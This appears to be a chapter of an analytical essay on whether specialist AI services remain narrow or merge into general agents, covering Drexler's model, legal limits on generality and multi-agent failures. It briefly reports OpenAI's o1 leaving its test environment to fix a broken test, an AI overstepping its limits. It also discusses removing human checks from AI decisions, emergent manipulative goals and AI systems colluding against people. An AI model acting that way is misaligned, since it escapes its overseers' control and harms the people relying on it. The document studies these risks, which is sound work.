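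Ngo also doubts that people can divide every complex task into parts. While writing his critique, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revised it as he went. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the critique. A developer could let the services learn their own ways of exchanging information, but then people might not be able to tell what each one was doing.

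He sums up his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure it is safe, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

Ngo's dilemma is that weaker services are safer but stronger ones are more competitive. It is less serious for a service like AlphaFold, which is extremely powerful at its task but only outputs the shape of a protein, so its power does not make it much harder to control. It is more serious for a service that plans a company's strategy, because that service gets better by taking more of the world into account. A world of specialists could contain many systems like AlphaFold and still face the dilemma in the few jobs that involve planning and coordination.

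Drexler answers this kind of objection by arguing that a general agent would face the same difficulty, because it would need the same range of abilities and the same means of coordinating them, only hidden inside one system. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a general agent would be simpler, but it does not show that separate services could match a general agent. Parts that are trained together can exchange whatever signals work best, whereas a developer who wants to inspect each part has to limit those signals.

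### Merging specialists that need the same abilities

People use most of the same mental abilities for nearly everything they do. Ngo argues that if many AI services also need similar abilities, unifying them will probably be more efficient.

Merging specialists avoids the cost of developing their shared abilities more than once. Suppose that these abilities cost *s* to develop and that each domain costs a further *d*. Then *n* separate specialists cost *n*(*s* + *d*), one merged system costs *s* + *nd*, and merging saves (*n* − 1)*s*. If the shared abilities cost $80 million and each of twenty domains costs $10 million, both invented figures, the separate specialists cost $1.8 billion and the merged system costs $280 million. Negative transfer between tasks would reduce the saving, but in this example it would have to add $1.52 billion to the cost of the merged system to cancel the saving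 completely.

Ngo adds that a merged system would be even more valuable if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, since nobody would have to retrain it for each one. He thinks such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

Drexler argues that optimisation favours narrow systems. If developers optimise a system for one task and count the cost of computing power, he says, they will strip out every ability the task doesn't need, much as a race car is built without room for a load of passengers. This is a sound point about running costs, but the calculation above concerns development costs. A developer can save on both by building the shared abilities once and then adapting them into twenty small products.

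That would also cost about $280 million. Customers would see twenty specialists, but these would all be built on a general-purpose model, which its owner could sell directly at any time. Much of the industry already works like this. Medical products such as OpenEvidence, for example, are adapted language models. So this route may not involve merging specialists at all, because the cheapest way to make many of them may be to start with a general model.

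### Cutting out the people

If the specialist systems are unconnected, the shop owner is the only general intelligence in the arrangement. Removing her would require replacing her with another general system.

Cost and speed put pressure on firms to combine their narrow AI systems. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can't improve on one system's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out, so the company has no reason to keep the executive. Ngo expects firms to consolidate them into a single system that makes decisions, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

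The case for having a person check an AI system's decisions can disappear. Suppose a manager overrules the system in 2 percent of cases, and half of these changes improve the outcome while half worsen it by the same amount. The manager's judgement then adds nothing on average, but the company still pays the salary and waits for each approval. *From AGI to ASI* gives a further reason for central control by AI. Human organisations need layers of management partly because one person can talk to only so many others, whereas an AI chief executive could communicate with every employee.

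Drexler thinks senior people will keep their authority, because handing AI systems increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits unless people were very confident that the systems shared their preferences. Leaders could still act quickly by choosing from a set of excellent options, or by approving in advance a strategy that allowed for emergencies.

This is convincing for heads of government and business owners. The shop owner can keep the final say for as long as she likes. The argument is much less convincing for employees, because someone else decides whether they keep their authority. A bank's directors, for example, could keep their own jobs and replace every loan officer. Drexler allows for this when he says that more powerful people might remove a decision maker they no longer trust.

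People could also stay in the process without controlling it. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a network of agents that hires humans for narrow expert tasks or physical work but sets the objectives itself. They would still count this as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, so an observer could learn very little from counting the people involved.

### Using AI services to build a general agent

Drexler's model includes services that develop other services. If these became good enough to automate most AI research, someone could use them to build a general agent. *From AGI to ASI* treats this kind of recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new algorithms and groups of agents. It finds no historical precedent for forecasting the result, which could be anything from explosive progress to progress that stalls fairly quickly.

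Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value". People value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and no single service needs every ability. People also need a way to get new services, which automated development would provide. Keeping services separate also lets independent systems compete and check one another's work, which is harder when one agent does everything.

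The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that someone might build a general agent anyway. If superhuman AI services existed, a developer could take one that makes plans, connect it to one that carries them out, and give both access to other services over the internet. Dai saw no reason this would require a great breakthrough. Drexler hoped people would have time to use AI services to prepare defences before general agents arrived, but Dai thought the services and the agents would arrive almost together. And if a general agent offered a chance to take power before others had prepared, some people would find that chance very compelling.

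One answer to Dai is that a planner and an executor joined in this way would still be safer than a single opaque agent, because a person could read the plan before it was carried out. Dai replied that a developer in a hurry could remove that step and train the planner to write plans for machines. I think Dai has the stronger argument. Drexler's argument shows that most customers would not need a general agent, but a single capable developer who wanted one could still build one.

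Drexler concedes much of this in his own report. He describes general agents as likely "unless actively prevented" and finds no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The remaining dispute is over how long the gap between specialist and general systems would last and whether people would use that time well.

### Letting advisers act

Gwern argued in 2016 that AI systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act. In Gwern's view, every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices. A system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and what to try next will learn more than one that waits for a person to make those choices. It will also be worth more to its owner, because it does the work instead of only recommending it.

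*Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason. Suppose someone asks an advisory system for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the system itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. The best plan may therefore be to let the system act.

Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies make their systems more agentic because customers want it, and that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One early example was OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

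According to *From AGI to ASI*, the later stages of training an AI system, which often consist of reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to match or overtake the initial stage, learning to predict large amounts of fixed data, in computing power. This weakens a possible defence of advisory tools, that most of a system's intelligence comes from prediction and that acting is only a small addition. That was a reasonable description of language models a few years ago, but it has become less accurate.

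Acting exposes a system to problems from outside its domain, though it does not by itself make the system broad. Self-driving cars act and are still narrow, and Drexler's model has always allowed for narrow services that act. A legal adviser that only drafts a contract can rely on legal knowledge alone, but one that also gets the contract signed has to arrange a meeting, answer the other side's questions about money, and notice that someone involved is upset. Each of these tasks gives the developer a reason to add another ability or connection. This route leads to general AI only when the job is open-ended, as many valuable jobs are.

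### Whether the whole would be one agent

Even if a set of specialists could do nearly anything, it would not have to behave as a single agent with a single goal. Much of Drexler's case for AI services depends on this.

Drexler's argument starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Drexler points out that these conditions are very easy to meet, so meeting them does not imply that highly capable AI systems must pursue goals in a sweeping way, as some writers have inferred. A system that never acts, or acts only once, meets the conditions. A translation system could meet them, however intelligent it was, and still do nothing but translate.

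A group of agents can also be inconsistent even if each agent is consistent. For example, three of the shop owner's advisers might rank her options as follows.

| Adviser | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Sell | Cut hours | Carry on |
| Money | Cut hours | Carry on | Sell |
| Law | Carry on | Sell | Cut hours |

Selling beats cutting her hours, cutting her hours beats carrying on, and carrying on beats selling, each by two votes to one. No utility function can produce this cycle, because it would have to score selling both higher and lower than carrying on. Drexler adds that a client can consult one service and ignore its competitor, which would be impossible if the services were one agent.

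So a society of specialists does not automatically turn into one agent, but developers can easily make it behave like one. If an orchestrator has its own objective and decides which advice to use, its ranking is the only one that counts, and the circle disappears. A company that wants quick and consistent decisions will probably prefer this to a panel of advisers that can't agree on an answer.

Drexler also warns that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones without any plan, and selection among AI services might do something similar. For example, a firm might try many combinations of pricing, advertising and advice services and keep those that bring customers back. After enough rounds, the surviving combination might act as if its goal were to make customers dependent, although no component had that goal.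 Drexler calls for research on how to design stable systems of services and on what such accidental agents would be like. This concession is important because a developer could follow his model carefully, test every component, and still miss the problem.

### How Drexler's forecast has held up

In 2019, Drexler expected developers to combine fairly narrow components into broader systems, as a self-driving car combines vision with planning. He also wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. He thought general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs and superhuman services would probably come first.

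A month after his report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Within a few years, a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Training on a broad range of text turned out to be a good way to produce all of these services at once, which is close to the opposite of what you would expect from the example of the race car and the bus.

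Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He mainly argued that general abilities can support focused roles. Developers still adapted models to particular tasks, and users still treated them as providers of services. But he accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents, and that such agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He now thought they would probably be developed, but still saw no good argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group.

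Parts of the original report have proved accurate. Most models still have fixed parameters once they are in use, so learning and performing remain separate, as Drexler said they could. AI systems have also begun to automate AI research through ordinary development work, without any one system rewriting itself.

The order of events is a bigger problem for him. He hoped that superhuman services would be available before general agents, so that people could use them for defence. In December 2026, general-purpose models already work as agents, while narrow superintelligences exist only in a few domains. His report remains a good guide to how people could organise AI systems, but it gives much less reason to expect that the systems will be narrow.

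### Signs that a set of specialists is becoming general

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise a patchwork AGI when it appears, because there would be no single system to test. They suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest tracking how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and looking for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information.

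Testing the orchestrator without its specialists shows whether a system's generality comes from the orchestrator or from the combination. Suppose, using invented figures, that a set of twenty specialists solves 85 percent of a broad collection of tasks, and that no specialist solves more than 8 percent on its own. If the orchestrator still solves 80 percent with every specialist switched off, it was already general and the specialists add little. If its score falls to 10 percent, the generality comes from the combination. Microsoft's diagnostic system resembled the 80 percent case, since the general-purpose model inside it accounted for most of its performance.

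Tomašev and colleagues suggested some of the signs below, and the others follow from the five routes. Each has an innocent explanation that an observer would need to rule out.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The set solves tasks in many domains that no member can solve | Give the whole set and each member the same tasks | The tasks are long but not varied |
| The orchestrator does well without the specialists | Switch the specialists off and test it again | The questions are easy |
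| The set handles a new domain without help from developers | Time how long it takes to become competent | The domain closely resembles an old one |
| The same few agents handle most difficult requests | Record which agents call which | They provide a simple common service, such as payments |
| People almost never change a recommendation | Insert some deliberate errors and count how many people catch | The advice is good and people check it properly |
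| The systems choose objectives and give people tasks | Trace each objective back to whoever set it | A person set the objective earlier |
| The systems commission or train new specialists | Count the new specialists that no person asked for | They are routine updates |

The signs in the first three rows concern breadth. The fourth could reflect either breadth or a growing centre of control, and the last three mostly concern agency. A set of specialist systems could show strong signs of breadth without agency, or the reverse, and the risks would differ.

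Tomašev and colleagues think the change may be continuous, so observers should follow trends as well as setting thresholds. A set of specialists whose time to master a new domain falls from six months to six days within a year deserves attention, even if it still fails most of the tests. Access is difficult in practice because the specialists, the orchestrator and their users may all belong to different organisations, and none may have records of the whole network.

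## How systems could be kept narrow by design and by law

Specialist systems could become general in several ways, so anyone who wants to keep them narrow has to choose what to limit, find a way to limit it, and check that developers comply. Most advocates of limits care more about preventing superintelligent general AI than about narrowness itself, which affects the rules they propose.

### What the advocates want

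Karl von Wendt argues in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* that people could have a wonderful future with narrow systems even if researchers never found a way to make AI reliably do what people want. He accepts that a self-improving AGI would combine the abilities of every narrow system anyone could develop, and could very likely do things that a whole network of them could not. But he objects that nobody could control it.

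Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, proposes detailed rules in *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, and strongly general if it can do many things its developers never trained it for and learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre would put the heaviest restrictions on systems with all three properties, but would still allow the "tool AI" he recommends, including superhuman narrow systems.

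In October 2025, the same institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and is favourable to AI tools, so the ban would not cover AlphaFold or any of the shop owner's five advisers. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures, from people as politically distant as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Because the statement is only a few lines long, the signatories could agree on the goal without agreeing on how to enforce the ban.

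### Choosing what to limit

A developer or government could limit what a system knows, which tasks it performs, what it can do without a person, or which other systems it can use. For the shop owner's health adviser, the four limits would work as follows.

| Limit | Effect on the health adviser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Its training data contains no law or finance | Its advice gets worse, because illness affects work and money |
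| Range of tasks | It answers only medical questions | The model behind it may still be general |
| Freedom to act | It can recommend a drug but not order one | People may approve everything it recommends |
| Access to other systems | It cannot exchange messages with the law adviser | The patient has to pass on the information herself |

Limiting a system's knowledge is the least promising of these options, because a narrow task can require broad knowledge, as Drexler's translation example shows. *Keep the Future Human* makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which need to understand a lot about the world to handle unusual situations safely.

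A developer can easily limit a general-purpose model's range of tasks by telling it to refuse other questions, but anyone who gets around the instructions has a general-purpose model again. The developer could instead train a small model on one task from the start. That limit is much harder to remove, but the developer gives up the advantages of building on a general model.

One way to limit a system's freedom to act is to limit its memory. The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* proposes freezing a network's parameters once it is in use, so that it can't form new memories. The essay argues that such a network could not carry out a plan with several stages because it would have no record of which stages it had finished. A commenter replied that many useful abilities need memory. However, a system with frozen parameters can still keep notes in a file and read them before each step. Most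 of today's AI agents have fixed parameters and still complete long tasks. A developer would have to restrict the notes as well, which would make the system less useful even within its own domain.

Limits on access most directly address the ways specialists can combine into a general system, but they also remove much of what customers like the shop owner want. A compromise would let advisers exchange a fixed set of facts, such as the expected date of dialysis, but not give each other open-ended tasks.

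### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

Developers can also try to remove one dangerous ability from a general-purpose model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It planned to let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and did not want to make freely available AI better at hacking.

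Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at attacking software as its later training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect.

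Both versions then took a test in which they had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and three attempts. It succeeded if it could make the target run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

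| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Further training had raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and removing the data lowered it by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But an attacker with the weights can try as often as they like, so this would probably be a small obstacle.

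Moonshot achieved its more modest aim. The cuts lowered its model's score on this test below that of DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten. The company also said its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The effect is probably small because hacking depends on skills that programmers also need. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it could fail and test its ideas, and ordinary debugging teaches all of this. Removing security texts from the training data leaves these skills in place. The same would probably happen if a developer removed law books but the model could still read contracts and reason about them. An ability that depends on rare facts, such as the recipe for a particular poison, might be easier to remove.

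K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. Moonshot's experiment therefore does not show how well filtering could work if a developer did it from the beginning. Doing so might have lowered the score further, but much of the difficulty would remain because the developer would still want a model that was good at coding.

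### Defining generality in law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be used in many other products. The definition applies however the owner markets the model, so a company could not escape it by selling a general-purpose model only as a tax adviser.

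"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission added a rough test in guidelines published in 2025. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines make an exception for models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if their training passed the threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

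A court could reasonably find that a superhuman health adviser is narrow or that it is not. It would do only medicine, but medicine includes tasks as different as reading scans, choosing drugs and comforting relatives.

The Act regulates general-purpose models but does not try to prevent them. *Keep the Future Human* criticises it for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and notes that it exempts military AI. A law to keep systems narrow would need similar definitions but much stronger consequences.

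### Licences, liability and computing caps

Aguirre's proposal supplies some of these consequences. He sorts systems into tiers by counting how many of his three properties are strong.

| Strong properties | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A simple chatbot | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | AlphaFold | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | A superhuman health adviser that orders drugs by itself | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
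| Three | An expert general agent | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, including an off switch nobody can remove |

The chatbot, the health adviser and the general agent are my examples. A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. Developers of the leading general-purpose agents of December 2026 would probably have to meet the bottom row's requirements.

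Counting a narrow system's properties can understate its danger. A virology system that only answers questions might be strong in intelligence alone, yet it could help someone make a biological weapon. Aguirre accepts this and would put such a system in a higher tier.

Because new regulation takes years, he would start with liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability and would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had been careful. A developer that showed its system was weak, narrow or passive would instead face ordinary liability, under which the victim has to prove fault.

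To see how this would encourage narrow design, suppose a system causes $10 million of harm a year and victims can prove fault in one case out of five. Ordinary liability would cost the developer $2 million a year, and strict liability $10 million, so keeping the system narrow would save $8 million a year. A developer who expected to earn $50 million more from a general system would build it anyway. Liability also can't deter harm that is too large for any company to pay for, which is one reason Aguirre wants regulation as well.

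He would also ban any system whose training took more than 10²⁷ FLOP or that ran at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. These caps would hardly affect narrow systems. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the training cap, so the caps would also allow quite powerful general-purpose models. They are a defence against superintelligence, and the other rules would have to keep systems narrow.

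The training cap would also need to fall over time. Aguirre cites a study that found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a cap that held their ability constant would have to be

10²⁷ / 2.5^*t* FLOP

after *t* years. After five years it would be about 10²⁵, and after ten about 10²³. By then, a rule that had once applied to a few giant data centres could apply to a great many ordinary businesses.

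### Checking compliance

Regulators could check a limit on computation more easily than any other limit, because training a large model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Aguirre suggests building controls into the chips. These could, for example, require a chip to get regular permission to keep running, or block it from connecting to chips that are not on an approved list.

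A regulator could also check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

But the amount of computation is a very poor guide to whether a model is narrow. A cryptographic proof of which code and data went into a model, which Aguirre also suggests, is more useful. An inspector could use it to confirm that a developer had trained a kidney model only on the approved medical texts. The inspector would still have to test what the model could do, since a model can gain abilities that nobody intended, as Kimi did.

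To test whether a system is narrow, examiners could give it tasks outside its domain, then retrain it on a fixed budget and test it again. If a health-advice system learned to draft good contracts after $10,000 of extra training, its narrowness would provide little protection. Examiners should also test the system with and without its connections to other systems. No set of tests can cover every task, but these would at least catch a general-purpose model sold as a specialist.

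The accusations against Moonshot suggest how hard it could be to enforce a rule that keeps AI systems narrow. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, US officials also accused it of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable, one of Anthropic's models. If these accusations are true, Moonshot got around export controls and copied a rival's abilities. A developer could use the same methods to evade a narrowness rule.

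Published weights are an even bigger problem because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with enough skill can retrain it to restore what the developer removed. Aguirre would therefore not exempt open models, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

### Objections to restricting generality

Critics of a restriction can argue that nobody can draw a clear boundary between domains. Advice on living with kidney disease involves diet, money and marriage, and a health adviser barred from all three would be useless. Aguirre proposes precise limits for the few things he wants to ban, such as training above a certain size, and would leave unclear cases to regulators. This is reasonable, since the law already manages with rough boundaries between what a pharmacist and a doctor may do. But AI companies would stand to gain or lose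 a great deal of money from each decision, and they would push for domains to be as wide as possible.

A second difficulty is that people could connect permitted specialists into a general system. Aguirre allows such combinations if they stay under strict human control, and his caps count the computation of every network that contributes to an answer. But the caps alone would not prevent people from doing this, because twenty specialists that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would total 2 × 10²⁶, a fifth of the cap. His tiers would work better if regulators applied them to the connected set as well as to each specialist. Someone would then have to be responsible for the whole set, which is hard to arrange when its parts belong to different companies.

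A restriction could also give an advantage to any country that refused to join. Aguirre thinks that the United States and China each have a reason to avoid superintelligence regardless of what the other does, because neither could control it. An agreement with inspections and limits on chip exports to countries outside it would then assure each that the other was following the same policy. His argument is fairly strong for a ban on superintelligence, if both governments believe they couldn't control it, but much weaker for a rule that keeps all AI narrow. A country that used ordinary general-purpose models in its offices and factories would gain a commercial advantage without obviously risking disaster, so it would have more reason to cheat.

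Finally, a restriction would deprive people of some of the benefits of general AI. *Keep the Future Human* admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that people can wait for a safe system and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. This argument gives too little weight to the people who would die during the wait. For someone with kidney failure, a ten-year delay could matter more than anything else about AI policy.

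Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much risk it removes. If *p* is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, *L* the number of lives a catastrophe would cost and *D* the number lost through delay, a restriction saves lives on average when

*p* × *L* > *D*.

Suppose that a restriction delayed cures that would have saved a million people a year for ten years. With 8 billion people at risk, it would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by at least 0.125 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as the delay caused. Most of the disagreement is about how much a restriction would reduce that chance. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is far greater than 0.125%, while many sceptics doubt that a restriction would reduce it at all.

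People would also give up much less if they could keep the general-purpose models they already have. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth without any larger ones. That is a good argument for a ceiling on AI, but it doesn't support a purely narrow world, since GPT-4 was a general-purpose model.

### What a lasting restriction would need

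The rules would have to cover combinations of systems, and developers would have to comply with the rules before publishing any weights. A regulator would need the power to lower computing limits quickly. The EU took about three and a half years to bring a proposed law into force. At the rate Aguirre cites, the computation needed for a given result would fall about 25-fold in that time.

The United States and China would both have to take part, along with the countries that control the supply of chips. Their governments would need a way to detect cheating that did not depend on trusting one another. The permitted systems would also have to be good enough that most people had no strong reason to look for illegal ones, because a ban on something that millions of people find useful is very hard to enforce.

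As of December 2026, laws probably could not restrict the world to narrow AI. Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that comes close to the best closed models at coding, and no government can recall every copy. Capping the ability of new general-purpose systems is more realistic. Superhuman specialists would then exist alongside general-purpose models of limited ability, which is close to what Aguirre proposes.

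## What happens when specialist systems affect one another

Even if AI systems stayed narrow, thousands of them would act on the same people, roads and markets. Developers mostly test each system alone, so one that passes every test can still do harm when it interacts with others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the systems' goals. Systems with the same goal can fail to coordinate, and systems whose goals only partly overlap can come into conflict. Systems that are supposed to compete can also collude, cooperating at other people's expense.

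### Failure to coordinate

Driving on either side of the road is safe only if everyone chooses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as is the rule in America, and the other to pull over to the left, as is the convention in India. In simulated traffic, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The specialisation caused the failures because each model had learned a different rule.

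The shop owner's advisers could fail in the same way. Her health adviser might plan her treatment assuming she stops work in June, while her law adviser drafts a notice to her brother that takes effect in December. Either date would work, but the two plans conflict.

Two systems with the same goal can usually coordinate by communicating. One can share its plan and the other can follow it, because deception would help neither. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect coordination failures of this kind to become rarer as AI systems improve, except where there is no time to communicate or privacy rules forbid it. In those cases the systems need a convention set in advance. A law that stopped specialist systems from exchanging messages would make coordination harder, unless it still let them share fixed facts such as the date a client stops work.

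### How good advisers can harm the client they share

Conflict is harder to resolve because it doesn't come from a lack of information. A hypothetical architect with high blood pressure wants to become a partner in her firm. Her health adviser can make moderate demands, such as four hours of exercise a week, or firm ones, such as ten hours and no evening work. Her career adviser can ask for two late evenings a week or five. The developers score the health adviser on her health and the career adviser on her career. The numbers in the table are invented, and the health adviser's score comes first.

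| | Career adviser is moderate | Career adviser is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Health adviser is moderate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Health adviser is firm | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The health adviser does better by being firm whatever the career adviser does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the career adviser is moderate, and 2 instead of 1 if the career adviser is firm. The same is true for the career adviser, so both are firm and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had been moderate. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The architect sleeps too little and gives up half of each plan, yet neither adviser made a mistake by the standards of its own domain. Making the advisers more skilled would not help, and making them more persuasive would probably make the outcome worse.

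If the developers instead score both advisers on the sum of her health and her career, each gets 6 when both are moderate, 5 when one is firm and 4 when both are firm. Each adviser then does better by being moderate, whatever the other does.

The advisers don't have to share her overall goal completely. If each adds *w* times the other's score to its own, being moderate beats being firm against a moderate adviser when

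3 + 3*w* > 4 + *w*,

which means that *w* must be more than ½. Against a firm adviser the condition is 1 + 4*w* > 2 + 2*w*, which gives the same answer. So the health adviser can care more about her health than her career, as long as it gives her career more than half as much weight.

With this remedy, the health adviser has to predict how its advice will affect her career, so it needs much broader knowledge, even if its task stays narrow. Only the architect can say how much of her health she would give up for a partnership. A cruder solution is for her to limit the time she spends on all the advisers' recommendations to, say, twelve hours a week, though she would still have to divide those hours between them.

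Most of the experimental evidence on such conflicts comes from simulations. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. Newer models may do better, but Hammond and colleagues warn that greater ability can make these conflicts worse, because the parties also get better at pursuing their separate interests. They give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Restaurants could stop this by charging a deposit, which would change the assistant's incentives without requiring anyone to modify it.

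### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Two advisers that met repeatedly might learn to be moderate by retaliating whenever the other was firm. That would help the architect, but when sellers learn to retaliate against each other's price cuts in the same way, their customers pay higher prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed how this can happen in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and left the pricing to software. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same moment, remembering only the two prices from the round before. There were 225 possible pairs of remembered prices, so each program kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of how profitable each price would be in the long run. After every round it updated one entry:

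new estimate = (1 – *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round).

Here *α* controls how fast the program learns, and *δ*, set at 0.95, controls how much it values future profit. The method is Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually settled on those with the highest estimates. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

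Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 percent, the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. With two firms, profits ended up between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting they studied most closely, the figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

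To test whether prices were high simply because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and prices climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The original cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. When the researchers took away the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other, most of the extra profit disappeared.

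But the programs learned very slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take over 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about ten days at one a second. They began to raise prices much earlier, though, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

Real markets also provide some evidence. Many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28 percent where two stations competed, and by 9 percent across all markets with any competition. This fits collusion well, but researchers who see only market prices can't make one station cut its price to see how the other responds.

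The law is poorly prepared for this because antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and two programs that learned separately have not made one. The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleged something closer to a traditional cartel, in which competing landlords shared private data through one supplier. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, also gives arguments for such software. It can make rents follow the market more closely, which can lower them in a downturn, and better forecasts of demand may tempt a firm to undercut a cartel.

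One proposed remedy is to allow only widely spaced prices, which made collusion harder in one study. Regulators could also demand a copy of a firm's pricing program and test it as Calvano and colleagues did, by having a simulated rival cut its price and seeing whether the program retaliates. Unlike a human manager, a simple pricing program would not detect that it was being tested.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

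Collusion would be far more serious if expert advisers jointly deceived the people who consulted them. Drexler argues that developers can easily prevent this. Collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows and as they differ more in ability, knowledge, history and role. It is also harder if one dissenter can expose it, and if each system decides only once and the others cannot see its decision. Developers would want most of these conditions anyway. To get good answers, they would have several different systems make proposals and others criticise them. They would use fixed copies that do not remember earlier cases, and give each copy only the information its task required.

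The pricing programs worked under almost the opposite conditions. There were only two, they had the same design, and they competed repeatedly with every price visible to both. Collusion nearly vanished when the programs had no memory, which supports Drexler. Giving the firms different costs reduced collusion only a little, which is less encouraging for his argument about diversity. But the programs still had the same design, so this was a weak test of that argument.

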